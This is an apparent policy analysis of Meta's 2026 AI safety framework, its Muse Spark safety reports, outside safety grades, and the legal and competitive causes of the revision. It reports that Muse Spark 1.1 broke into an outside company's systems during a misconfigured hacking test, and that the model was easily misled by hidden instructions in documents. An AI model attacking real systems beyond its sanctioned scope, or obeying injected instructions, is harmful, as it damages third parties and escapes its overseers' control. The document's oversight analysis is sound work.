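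It is also unclear whether Muse Spark 1.3 had its own report. Meta promises one for an updated model if the update used substantially more computing power, crossed a risk threshold or made the model materially more capable in a dangerous domain. A modest improvement on version 1.2 might meet none of these conditions. Meta itself decides whether an update meets them, and a reader who finds no report can't tell whether Meta judged one unnecessary or forgot to publish it.

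The case for new documentation is strongest for Muse Spark Open, because the framework calls for an updated report when Meta opens a closed model. Meta's reports on Muse Spark and Contemplating explicitly excluded attackers who retrain the model, on the grounds that users did not have the weights, so those reports can't justify an open release, even if the models' refusal rates are good.

### Whether Meta kept its reporting promises

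Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, but the model's safety report is dated 28 April. Meta's launch-day announcement referred to the report as if it were already available. An earlier version may have existed, or Meta may have announced the report before it was ready, in which case people used the model for almost three weeks before they could read why Meta thought its safeguards were sufficient. The framework promises a timely report, which might allow such a delay, but it also describes the report as "published alongside" the release. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated the same month that Meta began selling that model.

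Meta tried early versions of Muse Spark on a small percentage of its users, after a preliminary assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. The framework allows this but requires Meta to describe in the final report what it learned. In April, Meta promised to report incidents and monitoring results from such trials for future models, which suggests that it had not reported them for Muse Spark.

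Meta's framework commits it to publishing a model spec. In April Meta tested Muse Spark against an "internal behavior specification", which serves the purpose of a model spec inside the company but doesn't fulfil that commitment. Meta was not late, because the framework sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the document has since become public. Without it, readers can see how often the model lied or flattered users but can't compare the results with what Meta intended.

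**Internal use.** None of the three reports has a section on the risks of Meta's own use of the models. Meta may have assessed those risks privately, since it promised summaries only to the authorities. That makes its promise about internal use the hardest for an outsider to check.

Meta did better on outside testing. Irregular and Apollo ran their own tests, and Gray Swan, a security company, measured how easily hidden instructions in a document or web page could mislead Muse Spark. The model did worse than every other model Gray Swan evaluated, and Meta published that result. It also included Apollo's finding in the summary on the report's first page. But Meta ran the most sensitive biological tests itself, and consultants reviewed only some of the answers.

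The April report names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the main people who decided the ratings, as the framework requires. The governance section of the July report mentions decision-making processes but names neither post. Meta presumably used the same process, but the July report is slightly less transparent about it, even though it covers a model Meta considered more dangerous.

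### The breach disclosed in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a hacking test, as Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Irregular had set up the test environment incorrectly and accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular had discovered the problem and told Meta. Neither Meta nor Irregular identified the hacked company.

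Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, citing The Information, reports that the model also changed something inside the victim's systems. Irregular told reporters that the model had not escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated. It said the cause was the same fault behind Claude models' breaches of three organizations, which Anthropic had disclosed the week before. OpenAI had also reported breaches, and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's disclosure as the third of its kind in recent weeks.

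Irregular published its own account on 14 August. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that the account did not give the total number of times a model had attacked a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of "marketing spin" and of making several breaches sound like one. The article also reports that the models generally believed the real computers were part of the exercise. If Muse Spark 1.1 believed that too, the breach is poor evidence of disobedience, because the model was doing what its testers had asked but on the wrong target.

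The breach is consistent with the model's low score on multi-stage attacks, since a real service may be much easier to enter than a network designed to be difficult. But it exposes a weakness in Meta's safety reasoning. Meta lowered the hacking risk to moderate by relying on safeguards that refuse dangerous requests and detect abusive customers. Those safeguards do little when Meta or its contractor deliberately asks a model to attack something. Safety then depends on whether the test environment is sealed, which Meta's public reports cover much less than refusals.

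Meta blamed Irregular, which does seem to have made the error. But under the framework, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessments, including those that outside companies run. Meta could have confirmed before the test began that the model couldn't reach the internet, which is a basic precaution with a powerful hacking model.

The framework requires Meta to update a model's report after a material change, and it lists a major incident as an example. The report of 9 July came before the disclosure, and someone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know about a break-in at a real company. Meta could argue that nothing material had changed, because it had already assumed the model might be high risk for hacking, but that would be a narrow reading. It is unclear whether Meta has updated the report or published the "full retrospective" that Stone promised.

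### The delayed Muse model

In mid-September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This is the clearest public claim that safety changed the date of a Meta release, and if it is accurate, Meta gave up some time against competitors Zuckerberg badly wanted to beat.

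He made the claim while suggesting that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that Meta could restrain itself. It is unclear which model he meant and whether the framework caused the delay. Muse Wonder is a plausible candidate, since Meta launched it about four weeks later. A failed test under the framework would be evidence that its thresholds can delay a release, whereas a security flaw found in an ordinary review would show only that Meta fixes bugs before launch. Meta could settle the question by publishing the result that caused the delay and what it changed before going ahead.

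## Outside ratings of Meta's safety policy before and after the reorganization

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded Meta four times. Meta's overall grade rose from F in 2024 to D after it published the 2025 framework. The grade was still D five months after Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, and rose to D+ in July 2026, after Meta rewrote the policy. The institute's reviewers credited the rewritten policy with more detail but concluded that Meta had weakened its promise to pause.

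### Four grades from one index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, each covering the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

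The table shows Meta's grades in every edition. It omits existential safety, where Meta got an F each time. The 2024 grades are from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the 2025 grades are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Date | Edition or event | Overall | Rank | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance | Information sharing |
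|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First index | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 | F | D+ | D | D- | F |
| **3 February 2025** | **Meta publishes the 2025 framework** | | | | | | | |
| **30 June 2025** | **Zuckerberg creates MSL** | | | | | | | |
| July 2025 | Summer 2025 | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | D |
| December 2025 | Winter 2025 | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | D+ | D | D+ | D | D- |
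| **7 April 2026** | **Date of the 2026 framework** | | | | | | | |
| July 2026 | Summer 2026 | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | C- | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ |

Publishing a framework at all made the clearest difference to Meta's grades. Its grade in that domain rose from F to D+, its largest improvement in any domain between two editions. The July 2025 edition came out within weeks of Zuckerberg's memo, so it mostly reflects Meta before MSL.

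Meta's score rose by only 0.04 in the December edition, the first meaningful test of the new organization. Its governance score rose slightly and its information-sharing score fell slightly. If the reorganization had changed Meta's safety practices by then, the change barely affected its scores.

The institute's evidence sheets list a version 1.1 of the 2025 framework, last updated on 14 July 2025, two weeks after the memo. Meta probably did not edit the policy that July, and if it did, the edit did not change its framework grade in December.

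The 2026 framework probably explains at most about half of the rise in Meta's latest score. Judging by the published scores, a D+ runs from 1.3 to just under 1.7 and a C- from 1.7 to just under 2.0, so Meta's framework grade rose by less than 0.7 when it went from D+ to C-. That domain is one sixth of the total, so it contributed less than 0.12 of the overall gain of 0.22. The rest came from risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The panel noted that Meta had run more internal and external tests, though none on whether its models could manipulate people.

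Meta's grade for current harms fell, which limited its overall gain. The institute had added two indicators to that domain, on serious incidents and military use. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury verdict against it.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth as xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it in December, both fell below 0.9. Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, and it is still far behind Google DeepMind, which is third with 2.01.

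### What a framework earns points for

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates companies on narrower criteria. It published its first ratings in October 2024, when Meta had no framework. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) lists Meta among the companies that SaferAI found inadequate. Meta had a policy by the second round, in July 2025, and scored 22 percent, third of five companies, behind Anthropic (35 percent) and OpenAI (33 percent).

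According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI rated companies on 65 criteria. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework does not mention the practice and 100 percent if it has carried out the practice in an exemplary way. SaferAI researchers later calculated that even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51 percent.

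The detailed scores show where Meta did well. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Meta has 33 percent, the highest of the five companies. It did poorly on covering known risks (13 percent) and got nothing for searching for unknown ones. Those two parts carry 60 percent of the weight, so nearly all of its score must have come from the remaining part, risk modeling:

(33 − 0.4 × 13) / 0.4 ≈ 70 percent

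Meta's 2025 framework was based on risk modeling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. The method was therefore a strength, even though the framework covered few dangers.

Meta also ranked first on risk analysis, with 36 percent, in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It scored 90 percent for describing in words how much risk it would accept, but zero for quantifying that risk, since it gave no numbers. xAI, which did give numbers, scored 57 percent for setting a risk tolerance, compared with Meta's 24 percent.

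Together these two groups of criteria make up half of the total. If they belong to the same assessment as the overall score of 22 percent, Meta averaged about 10 percent on the other half, which covers safeguards and governance. That score seems harsh on the safeguards, but it fits a policy under which an unidentified leadership team made the decisions. It also suggests that Meta could gain points easily by naming responsible executives, as it did in 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but it is unclear how the new framework scored.

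The two raters are not fully independent, because the institute took its list of indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain from SaferAI. The institute's own panel still decides the grades. If both raters find the same weakness, that may be partly because they looked for it in the same way.

An earlier academic grading, which used different criteria, rated Meta more favorably. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge gave Meta's safety policies 48 percent and Google DeepMind's 75 percent, at a time when DeepMind was still preparing its first framework. Meta did well on prioritizing research into AI's risks, so it could earn a respectable score without having promised to hold back a dangerous model.

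METR (2025) compared Meta's first framework with eleven others but did not score them. METR published its later comparison in December 2025, too early to cover Meta's 2026 framework.

### How reviewers judged the 2026 framework

The institute's panel gave Meta a C- for its framework, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but ahead of xAI. On the institute's scale, a C means a basic framework that outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. The panel praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", which is consistent with SaferAI's scores for the framework's first version.

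The panel's complaint that Meta leaves "thresholds undisclosed" is fair for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta gives no test score at which a model becomes high risk. But the institute's own evidence sheets record numerical criteria for hacking and loss of control, so the complaint is too broad.

The panel's findings on oversight are better supported. The framework includes no internal or external audit, and it gives the board no stated power over whether Meta develops or deploys a model. Anthropic, by comparison, has promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year. In August, two months after the panel's cutoff for evidence, Zuckerberg promised to give the board a role in releases.

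The panel also objected that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". This is true of some hacking outcomes, but the policy covers more models and more kinds of danger overall.

The panel's opinion of Meta seems most divided on pausing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this retreat in its headline but also reported Meta's better rank. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to match their safety measures to their models' capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute.

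Meta dropped the word "Stop" from its table of ratings, so the criticism fits the table better than the full text, which would still require Meta to halt work on some critical models. The institute also criticizes the industry for making pauses depend on what competitors do. It documents such conditions for Anthropic and OpenAI but quotes none from Meta's framework.

The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether those who cared most about pausing marked Meta down for the softer wording. On average, the panel must have decided that the added detail outweighed this change. That seems right for the document as a whole, but it doesn't address the concern of anyone who thinks the promise to stop was the part that mattered.

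The institute lists Meta's loss-of-control provisions among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety, but reports that panelists found such efforts "entirely inadequate". Meta still received an F in this domain, which covers technical safety research and support for outside researchers as well as the policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

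The panel noticed that Meta's attitude toward the risks of advanced AI had shifted "after the leadership reshuffle". This is stronger evidence that the attitude changed than that the new leaders caused the change, because Meta's models had also become more capable in the same period and new AI laws were coming into force.

### Whistleblowing and Meta's own answers

Meta's governance grade rose from D to D+ in 2026. Meta does not publish its full whistleblower policy, but it gave the institute some details in a survey. The panel considered the policy reasonable on paper but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. An engineer deciding whether to report a dangerous model would probably pay more attention to how Meta had treated earlier critics than to the written policy.

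Meta does not appear to have publicly disputed or welcomed its 2026 grade. The nearest thing to a response is its answers to the institute's survey, in which it described its framework as "substantially implemented", the second-highest of four options. The institute asked companies that chose this option to list what was still missing, but Meta's published answer contains no list. Meta also said it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final round of safety tests.

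When asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and controllable, Meta said yes and linked to the 2026 framework. The panel evidently didn't consider the framework such a plan. The framework is useful for deciding whether to release the next model, but it doesn't explain how Meta would control a system more intelligent than the people testing it.

### How a score can rise when a promise weakens

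Suppose a company revises its safety policy to include better threat models, some numerical thresholds and the names of the executives in charge, but also replaces a promise to halt development with a promise to continue carefully. A reviewer might score the two versions as follows, counting the promise to halt as part of risk treatment. The scores are invented, but the four indicators are those the institute uses for safety frameworks.

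| Indicator | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Risk treatment | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Risk governance | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average, with equal weights | 1.25 (D) | 1.75 (C-) |
| Average, with risk treatment worth 70 percent and the others 10 percent each | 1.7 (C-) | 1.3 (D+) |

The company's grade improves if a reviewer weights everything equally, but a reviewer who thinks the promise to halt matters most would lower it on the same facts. Both results would be legitimate because the institute lets reviewers choose their own weights. Meta's rise from D+ to C- therefore can't show whether the panel thought Meta's commitments had become stronger or only clearer.

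Some indicators reward disclosure even more directly. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Five companies did so for the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), writing for the institute, called "a win for transparency". Answering the survey does make a company more transparent, but it doesn't make its models safer. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. Meta was unlikely to get that point because it has a division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, dedicated to superintelligence, and withholding the point measures a disagreement about policy more than a failure of safety.

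The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also gave its July 2026 grade before Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems, and before Meta released Muse Spark's weights in October. Those events test how Meta carries out its policy, so the next edition should show more about that than any of the first four.

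## Law, competition and leadership as explanations for the revision

California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice best explain most of the new duties in Meta's 2026 framework, and in places Meta's wording matches the California statute almost exactly. Muse Spark's test results probably explain why Meta dropped the label "Do not release". The new leaders influenced the framework's vocabulary and its list of responsible roles, but little public evidence connects them with any other change. The removal of "Stop" is the hardest change to explain.

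### The order of events

The last column counts the days from each event to the next framework that Meta published.

| Date | Event | Kind | Days to next framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | Meta confirms the dispersal of the Responsible AI team | Organization | 443 |
| 21 May 2024 | Meta signs the Seoul commitments | Policy | 258 |
| **3 February 2025** | **Meta publishes the 2025 framework** | **Policy** | **428** |
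| 1 April 2025 | Joelle Pineau announces her departure | Organization | 371 |
| 30 June 2025 | Zuckerberg creates MSL | Organization | 281 |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice | Law | 271 |
| 18 July 2025 | Meta refuses to sign the code | Policy | 263 |
| 19 August 2025 | Wang divides MSL into four groups | Organization | 231 |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Law | 190 |
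| 22 October 2025 | Wang cuts about 600 jobs | Organization | 167 |
| 19 November 2025 | Yann LeCun announces his departure | Organization | 139 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Law | 96 |
| **7 April 2026** | **Date of the 2026 framework** | **Policy** | |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark | Release | |

The Seoul commitments set the deadline for Meta's first framework, so the 443 days between the dispersal of the Responsible AI team and that framework provide little evidence about cause. Ahead of the UK's AI safety summit in early November 2023, Meta told the British government in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that it would "continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", but it broke up the team within weeks.

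The gaps of 281 and 167 days before the second framework are not much more informative, because Meta reorganized so often. Between April and November 2025, no more than 90 days separated one organizational event in the table from the next. The one-day gap between the framework's date and Muse Spark's launch is more informative, but it fits several explanations equally well, because Muse Spark was the new leaders' first model, Meta's first flagship since SB 53 took effect and its most capable model so far.

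### The case for the new leaders

In the first sentence of the 2026 framework, Meta states its vision to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". "Personal superintelligence" was also the title of Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter. The framework also gives authority to the Chief AI Officer, the post Zuckerberg created for Wang.

These details show who was in charge when Meta finished the text, but they don't show who wanted which changes. Anyone who held Wang's job would probably have appeared in the framework, and the opening sentence does not commit Meta to anything.

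The choice of tests is slightly better evidence. One of the framework's numerical criteria uses MASK, an honesty benchmark from Scale AI, Wang and Summer Yue's former company. The new loss-of-control domain also fits their outlook, since people who expect to build superintelligence have more reason to worry about controlling it than LeCun did. But most other developers' policies already covered related dangers in March 2025, so Meta might have added the domain under its old leaders.

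No known account links anyone's departure to a particular clause. This is not strong evidence against such a link, because former employees may be reluctant to talk about a company that has enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

Zuckerberg was chief executive throughout, so any change in leadership's attitude may have come from him rather than Wang. Other departments also mattered. Less than three weeks after Wang took over the AI teams, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the EU code.

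### The match with California's law

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face civil penalties (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

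Several provisions that Meta added in April closely resemble the law:

| Subject | SB 53 | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | "at least 10^26 integer or floating point operations" |
| Training that counts | "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning training, and other training steps" |
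| Risks of internal use | "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk", sent to the state | "a summary of these assessments", sent to "relevant authorities" |
| Changes to the framework | "a justification for that modification" | "a justification for the modification" |
| Review | "at least once per year" | "at least annually" |

The computing threshold suggests that American law influenced the revision. Meta chose the American figure, which is ten times the 10^25 that the EU's AI Act uses to identify the models it regulates most strictly. Meta's planned whistleblower protocol also covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", wording that closely follows the employee protections SB 53 added to California's labor code.

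The closest match is in a less prominent passage, where Meta discusses AI-controlled drones and machinery. SB 53 covers certain crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and Meta uses the same phrase. Whoever wrote that passage had very likely read the statute or something derived from it.

SB 53 may also explain some of the more substantive changes. Under the law, a risk can be catastrophic if a model would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company would miss some of those risks if it looked only for models that uniquely enable a disaster. This gave Meta a legal reason to adopt "substantially contribute", which it defines as being "a material factor".

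SB 53 also disregards information that people could find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). Meta made a similar change to its "net new" test, which now considers what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta also narrowed the hacking outcomes to those causing mass casualties or significant financial loss, which resembles the law's focus on deaths and damage.

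In 2024 Meta lobbied against SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The following year it opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups and asked the federal government to override state AI laws. This opposition makes it less likely that Meta would have voluntarily sent the authorities summaries of its internal risks.

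### Where the legal explanation falls short

Meta does not name SB 53 in the framework or its announcement. The closest reference is its promise to publish extra reports when "evolving regulatory requirements" make them appropriate.

The revision's date also complicates the legal explanation. Meta is not known to have published any document by 1 January 2026 to comply with SB 53. Anthropic was the first major AI company to describe its compliance plans, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Meta still had its 2025 framework, but it had no process for reporting the risks of internal use and no section on serious incidents, both of which the law requires a framework to address.

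Meta may not have needed a new document in January. The law covers a company only once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold, and it is unclear when Meta first did so. If Muse Spark was Meta's first such model, the spring date makes sense. If the law already covered Meta in January, the company may have spent 96 days with an inadequate framework.

Meta's revised policy also matches SB 53 only in part. The law includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Meta left out of its ratings in April. It also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model, whereas Meta promises a report only "in a timely manner". This difference matters if the law covered Muse Spark, because the full safety report is dated 20 days after the launch. Meta could argue that its launch-day announcement, which briefly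 described some of the results, was enough.

A more general objection is that lawmakers may have copied the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the modest state bills that passed "mirror industrial practice". California's legislators also acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Meta could have borrowed annual reviews or internal-use assessments from its rivals rather than from the law. That would explain why its policy and the laws cover the same topics, but it would be a weaker explanation for the phrases they share.

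### The European code that Meta refused to sign

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Kaplan rejected the code for Meta, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025).

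Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice did not exempt it from the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for new general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies that don't sign can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Meta would therefore need other evidence to show European regulators, and its own framework was an obvious candidate.

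Parts of the framework appear to be adapted from the code. Meta promises to update the policy if it has reason to believe that the policy's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined", or every twelve months, "whichever is sooner". The code has nearly the same trigger for reassessing a framework. It also asks companies to consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months, which Meta's framework includes too. California's law requires an annual review but has no similar wording.

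Meta probably also borrowed "loss of control" from the code. The Commission named "loss of control over the model" among the risks that companies must manage, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta's definition uses the same three verbs and adds "contain".

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had suggested soon after the code was published that it might shape expectations around the world, and Meta's framework looks like an example. But the code also requires companies to assess whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and Meta did not make that one of its risk domains. Google DeepMind did add manipulation to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

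### What rivals had done to their own promises

Three leading rivals also weakened their commitments to pause, and two of them probably did so before MSL existed:

- **Google DeepMind:** The likeliest revision is that of 4 February 2025, the day after Meta published its first framework. In it, the company wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
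- **OpenAI:** On 15 April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- **Anthropic:** On 24 February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

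Meta cited none of these changes and did not adopt a condition of this kind. Its text is firmer than theirs in this respect, because Meta's duty to add safeguards does not depend on what competitors do.

Competition may still have affected the wording. Once OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises conditional, an unconditional instruction to "Stop" put Meta at more of a disadvantage, and after Anthropic's revision in February 2026, Meta could remove the word without standing out. That revision probably came too late to shape much else, because Meta had only six weeks left to finish a 44-page document.

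The rivals' changes also weaken the case that Meta's new leaders were the main cause of the revision. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all retreated from pausing without replacing their chief executives or hiring an outsider to run their AI work.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. These statements came too late to influence Meta's revision, but they show how reluctant the leading companies were to stop alone.

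### A model that tested high

Meta said in its announcement that more capable models required a new approach: "Advanced models require an advanced approach to safety". Muse Spark's results make this explanation credible. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological weapons, which meant "Do not release" under the old table of ratings.

Meta could have kept the old label and still launched the model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. But it had decided to publish the rating each model received before safeguards were applied. Under the old label, readers would have seen Meta's new flagship in the "Do not release" category on the day it appeared in the Meta AI app. The people writing the framework almost certainly knew this, because Meta must have done most of its testing before the launch.

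The 2025 rules measured uplift against existing AI models, so Meta might have avoided a high rating under them by pointing to the open-weight model that performed about as well. But that argument would have been harder to defend than a new label.

Meta also added two types of deployment that suited its new business, which brought the framework partly into line with what the company was already doing. In 2025 Meta distinguished only between internal, limited and full release. In 2026 it separated closed releases from open ones and added "controlled deployment", the kind of limited trial it had already run with early versions of Muse Spark.

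### Why "Stop" disappeared

Capability alone doesn't explain the change at the critical level, because Meta is not known to have rated any model critical. The wider definition of critical risk, which now covers harm from continued development, may partly explain it. Under that definition, a model like Muse Spark could come close to the critical level while Meta was still training it. If Meta had widened the definition and kept "Stop", it might have had to halt its most important project.

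The law also gave Meta a reason to avoid absolute promises. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked embarrassment. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they do. A lawyer might therefore have advised Meta to replace "Stop" with a commitment that was easier to meet. In that case, the law would have weakened the safety promises it was meant to make enforceable.

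Two facts weaken this theory. A later passage in the framework sets a stricter condition for developing critical models, and a lawyer trying to limit Meta's obligations would presumably have softened that too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made their own promises conditional before California enacted SB 53.

Meta could have taken the replacement wording from the EU code. The code is meant to ensure that the risks from a company's models "are acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Meta now allows development to continue if risks are "within acceptable levels". But Meta had already written in 2025 of keeping risks within "tolerable levels", so it did not need the code for the idea.

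New leaders who wanted to move faster would also have had a motive to remove "Stop". Wang and Zuckerberg both emphasized speed when they reorganized MSL, though neither is known to have commented on this clause. The wider trigger and rivals' weaker promises together seem the most likely explanation, but this is a guess.

### Sorting the changes

The table gives the explanation that fits each change best, and the strongest alternative.

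| Change in 2026 | Best explanation | Main alternative | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 calculations | California's law | Industry practice | High |
| Summaries of internal-use risks for authorities | California's law | EU rules | High |
| Whistleblower protocol | California's law | Criticism of Meta's record | High |
| Twelve-month review and its triggers | EU code | California's law | High |
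| "Substantially contribute" as a standard | California's law | More capable models | Moderate |
| Loss of control as a domain | EU code | New leaders and staff | Moderate |
| "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations" | Muse Spark's high rating | Competition | Moderate |
| Separate rules for closed and controlled deployment | Meta's commercial plans | More capable models | Moderate |
| Named posts | New leaders, for the titles | Law, for the decision to name anyone | Moderate |
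| "Personal superintelligence" | New leaders | None | High |
| "Stop" becomes "Develop with Mitigations" | Wider trigger and competition | Law or new leaders | Low |

Dated drafts of the framework would resolve most of the uncertainty. If a draft from before 30 June 2025 already lacked the word "Stop", Wang's appointment can't have caused the change. If the word was still there until late February 2026, Anthropic's revision becomes a more likely cause. If Meta removed it soon after getting its first alarming results for Muse Spark, the model's capabilities become a more likely cause.

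Comments on those drafts would be even more useful, since a lawyer who rewrote a clause to satisfy SB 53 would probably have cited the relevant section. Meta's records could also show when Muse Spark first tested high and who approved the final ratings table. An email in which Wang or Zuckerberg asked for softer language, or an objection from the safety staff that one of them overruled, would support the leadership explanation far better than the dates do.
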